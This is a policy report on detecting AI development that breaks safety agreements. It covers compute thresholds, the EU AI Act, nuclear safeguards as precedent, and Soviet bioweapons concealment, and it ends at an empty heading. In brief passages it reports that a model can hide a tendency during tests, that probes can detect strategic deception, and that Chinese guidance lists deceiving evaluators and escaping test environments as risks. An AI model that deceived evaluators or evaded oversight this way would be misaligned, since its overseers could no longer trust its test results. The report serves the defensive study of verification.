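# Detecting AI development that ignores agreed safety principles and escapes international regulation

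## What would have to be detected, and what rules exist

Verification of AI development means gathering evidence to judge whether a party is keeping an agreement about how it builds advanced AI. The evidence may come from satellites, customs records, inspectors, employees or computer hardware. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, define a verification mechanism as a process or tool that gives one party greater confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. Governments would need such mechanisms if they agreed on safety principles for AI, such as testing models before release, protecting model files against theft, or limiting the largest training runs. So far, no such principles bind developers worldwide. The subject therefore includes both what outsiders can find out now and what a future agreement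 could check.

Detecting such development involves three easily confused questions: where the chips are, what they are computing, and whether the developer built the resulting model with the required care. A satellite image may answer the first question for one building without answering the other two. Even a complete record of the computation would not establish that anyone tested the model properly.

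### How a model is made

The AI models behind chatbots and coding assistants consist of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them. The weights start out random. In training, the model predicts what comes next in a piece of text, and an algorithm adjusts each weight so that the prediction would have been slightly better. After trillions of words, the weights encode a great deal about language and the world. Developers then usually train the model further, in additional runs, to follow instructions or solve harder problems. Any computation that produces or changes a model in this way is a training run.

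Inference means running the finished model to get answers from it. The weights are ordinary files, so a copy works as well as the original, and anyone with enough hardware can run it. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight.

Training and inference both consist mostly of huge numbers of multiplications and additions. Developers run them on specialised AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100 and its later Blackwell series, and connect thousands of chips into a cluster that can work on one task. Engineers call the total amount of calculation compute and count it in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Monitoring is harder because the same chips do both jobs, so a cluster that serves customers this month can train a new model next month without any change to the building.

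### Known developers and hidden sites

A developer could break an agreement at a site the monitoring body already knows about, for example by using a declared cluster for a larger training run than the rules allow, or by skipping a required test. The work could also happen at a site, or under a developer, that the monitoring body does not know about. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) bases its survey on this division, between unauthorised training runs and unauthorised data centres.

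The two breaches call for different evidence. At a known site, inspectors can interview people, audit records and examine chips, but it is hard to establish that the records are honest and complete. A hidden site has to be found first, by methods that don't need the suspect's permission. For this, Wasil and colleagues list remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. A well-known company might have both kinds of site, running a declared cluster impeccably and a second one in secret. For this reason, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, treats checking a declared figure and checking that no run has gone undeclared as separate tasks.

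Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that enforcement would fail first at hidden sites, not monitored ones. Inspectors at a monitored site can cut the power as a last resort, whatever the size of the permitted run. Hidden sites are harder to tell from ordinary buildings the smaller they are. The paper's confidence about known sites assumes a very intrusive regime, with every relevant chip in a monitored facility, and its analysis leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty objections. On hidden sites, it cites a count by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, which identified the facilities that house 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch looked only for large facilities that public sources could confirm, so a government with spies and subpoenas should do better, but the figure gives some idea of how many chips a search of public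 sources fails to locate.

### From a principle to a claim that someone can check

An inspector can't measure compliance with a principle as broad as "develop AI safely", so negotiators first have to turn governance goals into "concrete, checkable claims". That phrase comes from *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* gives the example that a given stock of compute "is only being used for inference and not training". This claim specifies what to inspect and what condition it must meet, and evidence could show it to be false.

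Principles differ a great deal in how well they survive this step.

| Principle | Claim to check | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|---|
| A cap on training compute | No training run exceeds 10^26 FLOP | Chip counts, running times, power records and training logs, plus grounds for believing that no chips are missing from the count |
| A required test before release | The developer ran a named test on this version of the model before its release date | Dated test records, and proof that the tested weights are the released weights |
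| "The model must not deceive" | No agreed claim | Behaviour in tests and measurements of the model's internal activity, neither of which settles the matter |

An inspector can check each declared run against the cap's numerical limit, but this doesn't prove that no run exceeded it, because the inspector could have missed an undeclared one. For the test requirement, an inspector would check that the test took place, and a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights file could show that the tested version is the one released. Deciding whether the test was good, or whether the developer should have released the model given the result, requires a further rule.

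The rule against deception fails earlier. Negotiators would first have to agree on what counts as deception, such as a false statement, a misleading silence, or a false statement that serves some aim of the model's. Even if they did, testing could not show that a model does not deceive. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, point out that a model that hides a tendency during a test produces the same record as a model without the tendency. More testing of the same sort does not separate the two. Tests can catch a model deceiving, and they can support narrower claims, for instance about bias or about what a model is able to do.

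Looking inside the model may help. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment with linear probes, which are simple statistical classifiers that read a model's internal activity as it answers. The probes caught 95–99% of strategically deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. At that rate, a million honest answers would still produce 10,000 false alarms, and the probes might not work as well on deception that researchers had not arranged. The method also requires access to the model's weights or internal activity, which outside verifiers do not normally have under current law. Seth and Sankarapu consider this line of research too immature to close the gap alone.

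Legislators have sometimes set a principle without specifying how to test compliance. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that human overseers be able to "correctly interpret" a system's output, but Seth and Sankarapu note that it sets no standard for how faithful the interpretation must be and no method for checking it.

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, they conclude that states could verify rules on AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, even on pessimistic technical and political assumptions. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because evidence about data centres bears most directly on what the chips are doing, while Seth and Sankarapu write about properties of the finished model.

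### The arithmetic of a compute cap

Since the cap is the most checkable of the three, it is worth seeing how the number arises. For a training run on identical chips:

**compute = chips × speed × utilisation × time**

Speed is the number of operations one chip can perform per second. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed the run achieves, which is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other.

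A training run of 10^26 FLOP that lasts six months would need roughly 16,000 H100 chips at 40% utilisation. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit number format common in training, and six months contain about 1.58 × 10^7 seconds, so each chip contributes 10^15 × 0.4 × 1.58 × 10^7, or about 6.3 × 10^21 FLOP. Dividing 10^26 by that gives the number of chips. At Koopmanschap and Barten's ratio of 10 megawatts for about 10,000 H100s, the cluster would draw about 16 megawatts.

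A developer that wants to stay inconspicuous can use fewer chips by training for longer or at lower precision. Over a full year, 8,000 chips would be enough. Switching to a less precise 8-bit format roughly doubles an H100's top speed, which could halve the number again. An inspector who knows only the number of chips and the running time can calculate the maximum compute, but not the exact amount. For example, 16,000 H100s running at full 16-bit speed for six months could perform at most about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the cap were higher than that, the chip count and running time would be enough to prove that the cluster complied during that period.

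Training compute can also be estimated as six times the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes in training. A model with a trillion weights and 17 trillion tokens comes to about 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues suggest checking a developer's declaration by comparing this estimate with the one from hardware. A developer that falsifies its chip records would then also have to falsify the size of its model or its training data to match.

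Erben and colleagues favour compute thresholds because a developer can estimate the figure before training starts, and a third party such as a cloud company may be able to confirm it without seeing trade secrets. Large amounts of compute are also expensive, so a threshold spares small developers. But a threshold works much less well as a measure of danger, because better algorithms keep getting more ability from the same compute, and models now gain ability from long reasoning at inference and from training on text that other models generated. Erben and colleagues therefore recommend using the threshold to pick out the ten to twenty most advanced models for scrutiny, and advise against using it to track a fixed level of capability.

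### The rules as of December 2026

No global framework governs the development of advanced AI. China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which was still a proposal in September 2026, according to The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*. The United States and China agreed that month on a channel for reporting AI incidents, but an analyst quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* said both governments would first need domestic systems that require their own companies to report.

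The European Union has gone furthest in law. Its AI Act covers general-purpose models, meaning models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat 10^23 FLOP of training compute, together with the ability to generate language, images or video, as the sign that a model is general-purpose. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries systemic risk. Its provider must evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack. By the formula above, 10^25 FLOP takes about 1,600 H100s over six months. According to a law firm's summary, WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the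 threshold and keep records of how it estimated the compute.

These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, request access to a model to evaluate it, require a provider to reduce risks, impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says the Commission prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and hold its formal powers in reserve. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reports that the powers reach any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered, and that refusing to answer an information request is itself grounds for a fine.

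The Act has two gaps as a detection system. First, it relies on providers to report their own compute estimates. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief that covers European, American and Chinese rules, warned that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight. The Commission's new right to examine models partly addresses this, but only for models it knows about. Second, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. A powerful model that a company or a state keeps for its own research may therefore never come under these duties.

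In the United States, California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to make disclosures and report incidents, and some other states also have reporting laws. Lee and Hedlin observe in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that neither federal law nor the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the industry pledge of September 2026, specifically obliges AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. Control of Congress changed in the November elections, but Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, expects the president's veto to remain a serious obstacle to a strong AI law.

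China's binding rules apply when a company provides a generative AI service to the public. Regulators can then inspect the training data, algorithms and product. China's safety framework for advanced models lists risks such as deceiving evaluators and escaping from test environments, but it is guidance, as the analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. Voluntary disclosure is patchy. Only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety results alongside any release in the past year, according to the research group Concordia AI, cited in The Korea Times.

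### What "outside the rules" can mean today

There is no international framework for AI developers to escape. A laboratory that trains a model with 10^26 FLOP in a country without an AI law, and never offers it in Europe, breaks no rule. A newspaper or intelligence service that discovered the laboratory would not have found a violation, though other governments might very much like to know about it.

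So "outside" currently covers several situations. A developer may break a law that applies to it, for example by withholding a notification from the Commission. Another may lawfully fall outside all such laws because of its location or because it keeps its model in-house. A developer may also break a voluntary promise, which harms its reputation but may have no other consequence. Finally, some computing capacity is unknown to outsiders, though its owners may be doing nothing objectionable with it.

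Under a treaty, secret training would be a breach for the states that joined. States that did not join could still lawfully train in secret, unless the members found some way to deny them chips. In the scheme of Koopmanschap and Barten, most existing chips enter the monitored system because their owners declare them when the agreement begins, and the rest have to be found. A monitoring body would have little to compare a country's declaration with unless it had an independent estimate of how many chips the country held before it signed.

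## How nuclear inspectors account for uranium and plutonium

For more than fifty years, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, have checked what governments declare about their nuclear material. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, lets five states keep nuclear weapons and obliges its other members to accept IAEA checks, known as safeguards, on all their nuclear material. Proposals for inspecting AI often use the IAEA as a model. How much of that model applies to AI depends on which of the agency's methods rely on the physics of uranium and plutonium.

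A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium or uranium with a high share of one isotope, uranium-235. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235. Enrichment plants use centrifuges to raise the share to a few per cent for most power reactors, and an operator can rearrange the same centrifuges to reach the 90% or so that weapons need. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and reprocessing plants separate it from the spent fuel. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, explains that obtaining this material is the hardest step in making a bomb, while design and assembly are relatively simple. The material is also unusually easy to track because it is rare and radioactive, so the IAEA concentrates on it.

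### From declaration to sample

Safeguards begin with a declaration in which the state lists its nuclear facilities, supplies their floor plans and reports how much material each one holds. According to Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, an inventory report gives the material's type, quantity, exact location and form (pellets, powder, gas or solution), along with any changes since the last report. Inspectors compare each building with its plans during and after construction, partly to check for hidden rooms.

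Even a false declaration is useful to inspectors, because the more detail it contains, the easier it is to disprove. Syria told the IAEA that it had bought a large quantity of barite, a heavy mineral, to shield hospital radiotherapy rooms, but the shipping papers listed the purpose as acid filtration. Syria had also stopped the deliveries after Israel bombed a building that the IAEA later judged "very likely" to have been an undeclared reactor.

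Inspectors then measure what the state has declared. Much of this is simple work, such as counting containers, weighing them and reading serial numbers. They also check the contents with radiation detectors and send small samples to laboratories. A state might take a lot of material from a few containers or a little from many, so inspectors make quick, rough checks of many containers and precise measurements of a random selection. If a state had tampered with one container in ten, a random sample of 29 would have a 95% chance of including at least one, since 0.9^29 is about 0.05. If it had tampered with one in a hundred, inspectors would need to sample about 300 for the same chance. According to Baker, the IAEA aims for a 90–95% chance of detection for the most sensitive material.

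Repeating every measurement at every visit would cost too much. Inspectors therefore seal containers and storage areas so they can tell whether anyone has opened them, and install cameras that record between visits. If the seals are intact and the recordings show nothing unusual, the earlier measurements still hold. The IAEA calls this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge". If it is broken, inspectors have to find and measure the material again.

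Environmental samples can reveal undeclared nuclear activity. An inspector wipes a surface with a cloth, and a laboratory checks the cloth for particles of nuclear material. Enrichment scatters distinctive particles that are hard to clean up completely, so even after the equipment is gone, a sample may show what a building was used for. At three suspected sites in Iran, such samples contained processed uranium that the Iranian government struggled to explain.

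The agency compares all this with trade data, satellite images, news reports and information from other governments. Krawec attributes the system's success to this cross-checking, because a state trying to deceive the IAEA has to keep its story consistent across sources it does not control.

### How much material, and how soon

Inspectors can't chase every missing gram, so the IAEA has settled on an amount that matters. It calls this a significant quantity, the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". The 2022 edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* gives these values, along with estimates of how long a state would need to turn each material into metal bomb components:

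| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in spent fuel | 8 kg or 25 kg, as above | 1–3 months |
| Low enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

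The IAEA bases its timeliness goals on these conversion times. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the agency's rule that inspectors should detect a diversion in roughly the time a state would need for conversion. The rule assumes that the state has already built the necessary plants, tested the process and assembled the rest of the bomb. In practice, Baker reports, the agency inspects every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material. Even the shortest interval is longer than the 7–10 days needed to convert plutonium metal, so a state that had prepared everything else could in theory finish a bomb between two monthly visits. Randomly timed inspections reduce that risk.

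The quantities are a compromise too. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”*, calculates that if the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often. The agency is chronically short of money, so any change in the value is a political matter among the member states. Some critics cited by Baker think a state could make a weapon with between an eighth and a half of the official amounts.

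### A material balance

At a plant that handles powders, liquids or gases, inspectors can't simply count items. They treat the plant like a bank account and compare the stock that should be there with the stock they find:

**material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock**

In a store of sealed fuel assemblies, the difference between the amount of material on record and the amount found should be zero, and any other result means that someone has made a mistake or removed something. In a plant that processes material in bulk, the difference is almost never zero, because some plutonium sticks to pipes and every scale and laboratory instrument has a margin of error. The inspector has to judge whether the difference is too large to be normal.

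A reprocessing plant might start the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receive 8,000 kg and ship 7,900 kg, leaving 600 kg on its books. If inspectors find only 520 kg, they have to determine whether the missing 80 kg, equal to ten significant quantities, was stolen.

Measurement error in the material balance can hide a large theft of plutonium. The IAEA expects a measurement uncertainty of 1% for plutonium reprocessing, or 80 kg for a plant that processes 8 tonnes a year. That 1% is one standard deviation, the typical size of the error, so a plant where nothing was stolen would still appear to have lost at least 80 kg in about one year out of six. If inspectors set the alarm at about 132 kg, they would get a false alarm one year in twenty, but they would detect a theft of 80 kg only about a quarter of the time. A theft would have to be about 263 kg, or 33 significant quantities, for them to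 detect it 95% of the time.

More frequent balances would reveal a sudden large theft much sooner. In a month the same plant would handle about 670 kg, and 1% of that is less than one significant quantity. But a thief could take a few kilograms every month and stay within the error each time, and a scale that always reads slightly low would produce the same pattern. The IAEA calls this slow removal "protracted diversion", and its glossary lists hiding a theft within the unaccounted material as a known method of concealment. Other methods are falsifying records, borrowing material from another plant during an inspection, and replacing real items with dummies.

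Seals, cameras and checks of the building's design are essential at a large plant. Baker found no public evidence that any state had ever tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under comprehensive safeguards, the type of agreement that covers all of a state's declared material. This may be because inspections deter diversion, because governments that want a bomb prefer to build a separate plant in secret, or both.

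### Iraq's undeclared programme

Iraq accepted inspections at its declared facilities while it ran a secret weapons programme, partly in buildings next to them. The inspectors did not notice the programme, which was discovered in 1991, after a US-led coalition had defeated Iraq in the Gulf War. Baker judges that Iraq had come close to making a weapon. Iraq had also planned to take uranium from a safeguarded reactor, but dropped the plan after coalition bombing destroyed other equipment it needed.

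The safeguards agreements of that period aimed to show that declared material stayed where it belonged. They gave inspectors very little power to look for material or plants that a state had not declared. According to the historical accounts that Baker reviews, the negotiators expected intelligence services to find and report secret plants, thought most states could not build a complete fuel cycle on their own, and believed governments would refuse wider access.

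After Iraq, the IAEA set out to check that declarations were complete as well as correct. A reform programme that began in 1993 led to the Model Additional Protocol in 1997. A state that adopts the protocol must declare related activities, such as manufacturing centrifuges, even where no nuclear material is present. Inspectors can also ask to take environmental samples anywhere in the country. A state that says it cannot open a particular place must make every reasonable effort to satisfy them in another way. Inspectors must give 24 hours' notice for most of these visits, but at declared sites the notice can be as little as two hours.

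Even with these powers, showing that a country has no secret facilities is slow. For 2021, the IAEA had not finished evaluating undeclared activities in 60 of the 132 states with both kinds of agreement. The agency also depends on others to tell it where to look. Baker counts four states in which it investigated what turned out to be undeclared facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the leads came mainly from intelligence agencies, and in Iraq, the UN Security Council had given inspectors exceptional powers. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) credits Iranian whistleblowers with exposing Iran's secret programme, whereas Baker finds it more convincing that US intelligence had tipped off the agency first.

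An AI inspectorate would have the same problem with hidden sites. Accurate records of declared chips would not reveal an undeclared cluster, just as the IAEA's accounting of declared material did not reveal Iraq's secret nuclear work. To find one, inspectors would also need the right to investigate undeclared sites and a source willing to tell them where to look.

### Iran after the strikes of June 2025

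Inspectors in Iran lost track of nuclear material they had previously accounted for. Before June 2025, they visited Iranian facilities almost daily. Israel began bombing nuclear sites on 13 June, the United States joined in, and Iran stopped admitting inspectors to the damaged sites. By November 2025, inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities (IAEA, 2025), but a second war began on 28 February 2026.

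According to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, the IAEA reported on 13 November 2026 that its inspectors could not verify the state or location of 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium, or of another 8,599.6 kg at lower enrichment. Most of the concern is about the smaller stock, which Iran had enriched to as much as 60%. At that level, it contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. The IAEA said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material, which is well short of finding that it had.

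Inspectors have never visited one of Iran's enrichment plants, at Isfahan. According to Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile*, Iran told the IAEA about the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors had planned to visit the next day, when the bombing started. Iran has still not let them in, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats suspect that the plant is in a tunnel complex, but its exact location is unconfirmed.

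The agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council in September, for the first time in 20 years. Inspectors entered only the Bushehr power station that month, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" on 19 November. A few days earlier, Iran's deputy foreign minister had said that inspectors could not return to the damaged sites until the war had ended permanently and Iran's conditions had been met, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*.

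Iran's stated reasons include an accusation that the United States and Israel use the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes. It also objects to a $20 million American reward for information on its nuclear work, which it says could tempt inspectors to spy. Whether or not the accusation is true, a list of sensitive sites is useful to an attacker, and a government that had declared its largest data centres to an international body would have the same worry. The IAEA also cannot force its way in. Wasil notes that it can inspect, assess evidence and report to the Security Council, but member states decide on any punishment.

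### Safeguards inside a state and arms control between states

*Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda's (2026) essay with James McKeon, distinguishes IAEA safeguards from arms control. Writers on AI often draw on the IAEA and on Cold War missile treaties as if they were one system. Under IAEA safeguards, inspectors check that a state's civilian nuclear programme really is civilian. Under arms control, states check on each other, and the terms are whatever the parties have agreed, such as a cap on the number of weapons, a ban on one type of missile, or an end to nuclear tests.

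The two kinds of verification can look very different in practice. The first American–Soviet arms agreements relied on satellites because the Soviet Union, fearing espionage, refused inspections. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, each side stationed monitors outside a missile assembly plant on the other's territory. Teams of 30 lived nearby and checked any vehicle or crate big enough to hold a banned missile. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* notes that two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, had the same first stage, but the treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors told them apart by the neutrons they gave off. Monitoring a ban on nuclear tests mostly doesn't require on-site inspectors, because about 300 sensor stations monitor for explosions and sample the air. They detected all six of North Korea's known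 tests.

The distinction matters for AI because the leading developers are in the United States and China, two of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states. The IAEA inspects only "selected facilities" in those countries, under voluntary agreements, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. Neither government has accepted the full safeguards it expects of countries such as Japan or Brazil. A limit on the largest American and Chinese training runs would therefore be closer to an arms control treaty, with each side checking the other. The IAEA model fits better where many countries with civilian data centres promise not to use them for prohibited training.

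A strict division would be hard to maintain, though, because American and Chinese companies would fear that inspections put them at a disadvantage. In the nuclear talks, non-nuclear states likewise worried that safeguards would burden their industries, so the nuclear-weapon states volunteered some of their own commercial plants for inspection. Panda and McKeon think the main obstacles to nuclear verification have always been political, and they expect the same for AI.

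### Nuclear material and AI, feature by feature

Inspectors under both kinds of agreement depend on objects they can find and measure. For AI, they might try to check the chips, the weights, or the testing, security and other safety precautions that an agreement requires of the developer.

| Feature | Uranium and plutonium | AI chips | Weights | Safety practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical signature | Radiation, and particles from processing | Power use and heat, much like other computing | None outside the computer | None |
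| Scarcity | Weapons material is scarce and hard to make | Few firms can make the best chips, but millions exist | Costly to create the first time | Depends on people and time, with no stock to measure |
| Copying | Impossible | Impossible without a chip factory | Almost free | Anyone can copy the paperwork without doing the work |
| Civilian use | Mostly reactor fuel, which needs far less enrichment than a bomb | Almost all use | Almost all use | The same practices serve civilian and military models |
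| Stability of the threshold | Physics sets it, and the official values rarely change | Falls as chips and training methods improve | No agreed threshold | Changes as tests and attacks improve |
| Is the measured thing the dangerous thing? | Very nearly: it is the bomb's essential ingredient | No, chips are a means of making and running models | Closer, but reading the numbers does not reveal what the model will do | No, it is evidence of care |

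Chips come closest to nuclear material because they are physical objects that can carry serial numbers and can't be copied like files. Baker even sees an advantage over uranium, since a few companies dominate the supply of advanced chips while uranium mines and processing plants are more widely spread. But a cluster leaves no traces like the particles from a centrifuge hall, and companies commonly own large clusters. A stock of 60% enriched uranium attracts suspicion because civilian reactors seldom need it, whereas a company with 16,000 H100 chips may be using them to serve many customers.

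A significant quantity of chips could be those 16,000 H100s, which could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in six months. They amount to about 0.08% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Epoch AI's count, close to the 0.1% that 8 kg represents in an 8-tonne plutonium plant. An inspectorate that had lost track of 1% of the world's chips could have missed a dozen such clusters. But chips are countable, so their accounts have no equivalent of plutonium stuck in a pipe. Any shortfall at a declared site would be a reason to investigate, though chips that never entered the register would be a greater danger.

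The IAEA's values for uranium have not changed since 1980, but a chip threshold would need regular revision because newer chips do more work and algorithmic progress reduces the work required. The time available for detection would also differ. A state needs weeks or months to turn most nuclear material into bomb components, but a cluster that serves customers can start training a model without any such conversion. Inspectors would have roughly the length of the training run to detect it.

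Model weights share almost none of nuclear material's useful features. They are expensive to create, which gives some protection against newcomers, but only until someone obtains a copy. A material balance would not reveal the theft, because a thief who copies a model leaves the original in place and the closing stock is unchanged. A cryptographic fingerprint would not help, because it can show that two files match but not how many other copies exist. Weights also have no equivalent of the neutrons that distinguished the SS-25 from the SS-20. Help Net Security makes this point about military models, saying that nobody can tell from the files alone whether a model would make a crisis worse or ignore an order to hold back.

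Unlike uranium and plutonium, safety practice consists of what people did or failed to do, such as running a test properly or acting on a worrying result. Most of the evidence is in records that the developer produces, so an inspector examining them would work more like a financial auditor than a nuclear inspector.

### Baker's case for treaties based on chips

Baker is more optimistic, with conditions, and considers only agreements on training that uses thousands of specialised chips in data centres. States would require the chips to have built-in features that help verification, such as an activity log that nobody can secretly alter. Inspectors would check that the chips were present and that their owners had not tampered with them. Baker then considers the main objections to such a system and asks whether states overcame objections at least as serious in nuclear arms control.

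Baker points out that nearly all states told the IAEA where their nuclear energy facilities were, and that the United States and the Soviet Union even exchanged the locations of nuclear missile bases. Inspectors later counted the warheads on missiles under soft covers that hid the warheads' design. The IAEA's verification budget for 2022 was about $150 million, and Baker roughly estimates that inspecting AI data centres would cost about the same or less, not counting the cost of developing and making suitable chips. Nuclear inspections also offer a legal precedent, since governments once regarded unannounced inspections as an unacceptable intrusion but accepted them after years of experience with weaker checks.

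The comparison holds only if governments prepare. They would need secure, affordable ways to check chips without exposing the owner's data. They would also need to set up an early, incomplete inspection system whose powers they could expand quickly when the political will appeared. Baker concludes that these steps would reduce the foreseeable difficulties to a level that states have managed before.

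Neither preparation is complete at the end of 2026. A compulsory inventory of data centre hardware is a sound idea, but Krawec rates its feasibility as low because no international body has the authority to inspect AI chips. The more hopeful estimate by Harack and colleagues also depended on a serious effort by states.

The nuclear record is also weaker evidence than it seems. Baker found no known major failure in the strongest system for each type of nuclear treaty, but also very few serious attempts to cheat. According to Baker, the Additional Protocol is almost untested against a state building a secret plant. Undetected cheating would also be missing from the record, although governments with nuclear weapons usually have reasons to reveal them.

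Baker wrote before inspectors lost track of Iran's uranium. The case shows how quickly verification can end. Inspectors had years of measurements and regular access, but a war cut them off within days. Iran had already stopped applying the Additional Protocol, so the case is not evidence that the strongest safeguards miss violations. Conflict might also disrupt verification of an AI agreement, since the states most worried about each other's models would also be the most likely to threaten each other's data centres.

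Technical differences also limit the argument. Baker acknowledges that nuclear inspectors have never had to verify how someone uses information technology, and that environmental sampling has no obvious equivalent for AI. One example from Baker is a rule requiring developers to use certain measures to reduce unintended behaviour when they train models for autonomous weapons. Chip logs might show that a developer carried out such training, but showing that the model then behaved as intended would require a different kind of evidence.

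Nuclear inspection is a good precedent for checking how many chips a declared site has and how much training they do, provided that governments make the preparations. It is a much weaker precedent for finding hidden sites, where the IAEA has depended on tips, and it offers little help in judging the quality of a developer's safety work. The choice of case also introduces a bias. Baker studied nuclear arms control because it has by far the longest record of verified agreements, which means that states had already found something they could measure and were willing to let others measure. States also agreed to ban biological weapons but never agreed on a way to verify the ban.

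## How the Soviet biological weapons programme stayed hidden

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 restricts germs and toxins according to their purpose. Members may keep them only in types and amounts that they can justify for peaceful or protective work, so a laboratory may grow anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. A weight threshold like the 8 kg used for plutonium would not work for anthrax, because a few cells can multiply into a large stock in an ordinary industrial tank. Compliance with many AI safety principles would also be hard to judge by measuring a quantity, because the principles concern how and why a developer did something.

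The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), Britain's draft provided for on-site verification and banned research as well as weapons, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions when they negotiated the final text. At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of a biological weapons programme that dated from 1928. The whole programme became illegal when the convention came into force in March 1975.

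### A weapons programme inside civilian science

The older Soviet programme had relied on natural germs, but the new one would use genetic engineering to make them hardier, deadlier or resistant to antibiotics. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) gives much of the credit for winning political support to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo. Soviet biology had fallen behind the West's, and Ovchinnikov probably concluded that the quickest way to get money for it was to promise weapons. He is quoted as saying that the party would not pay for ten new drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support", though the remark may be apocryphal.

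In 1974 the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Some of its factories made ordinary medical products, so the cover story was partly true. The defence, agriculture and health ministries ran other parts of the programme. Leitenberg counts 40–50 research, development and production sites in all, plus a test range on an island in the Aral Sea. By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 biological agents and the systems to deliver them.

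An inspector who looked only for stockpiles would have missed much of the threat, because at least seven or eight factories were ready to switch to making weapons if a major war seemed likely. They could have begun producing agents by the thousands of tons within a year of being ordered to switch. From 1986, the Politburo discussed destroying the stockpiles while keeping the rest of the programme.

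### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April 1979, anthrax killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials blamed meat from infected animals. American intelligence suspected an accident at a military laboratory in the city, but people do catch anthrax from meat, and outsiders could not visit to check. When Soviet doctors presented their account to American scientists in 1988, some of the scientists found it plausible.

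President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that military work had caused the outbreak. That year, a team led by Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, went to Sverdlovsk and found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. Livestock had died farther along the same line, a pattern that bad meat would not produce. The team published its findings in 1994, fifteen years after the outbreak. The accident gave other governments strong reason for suspicion at the time, but they could not settle the matter without access to the city and its people.

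### Defections, denials and site visits

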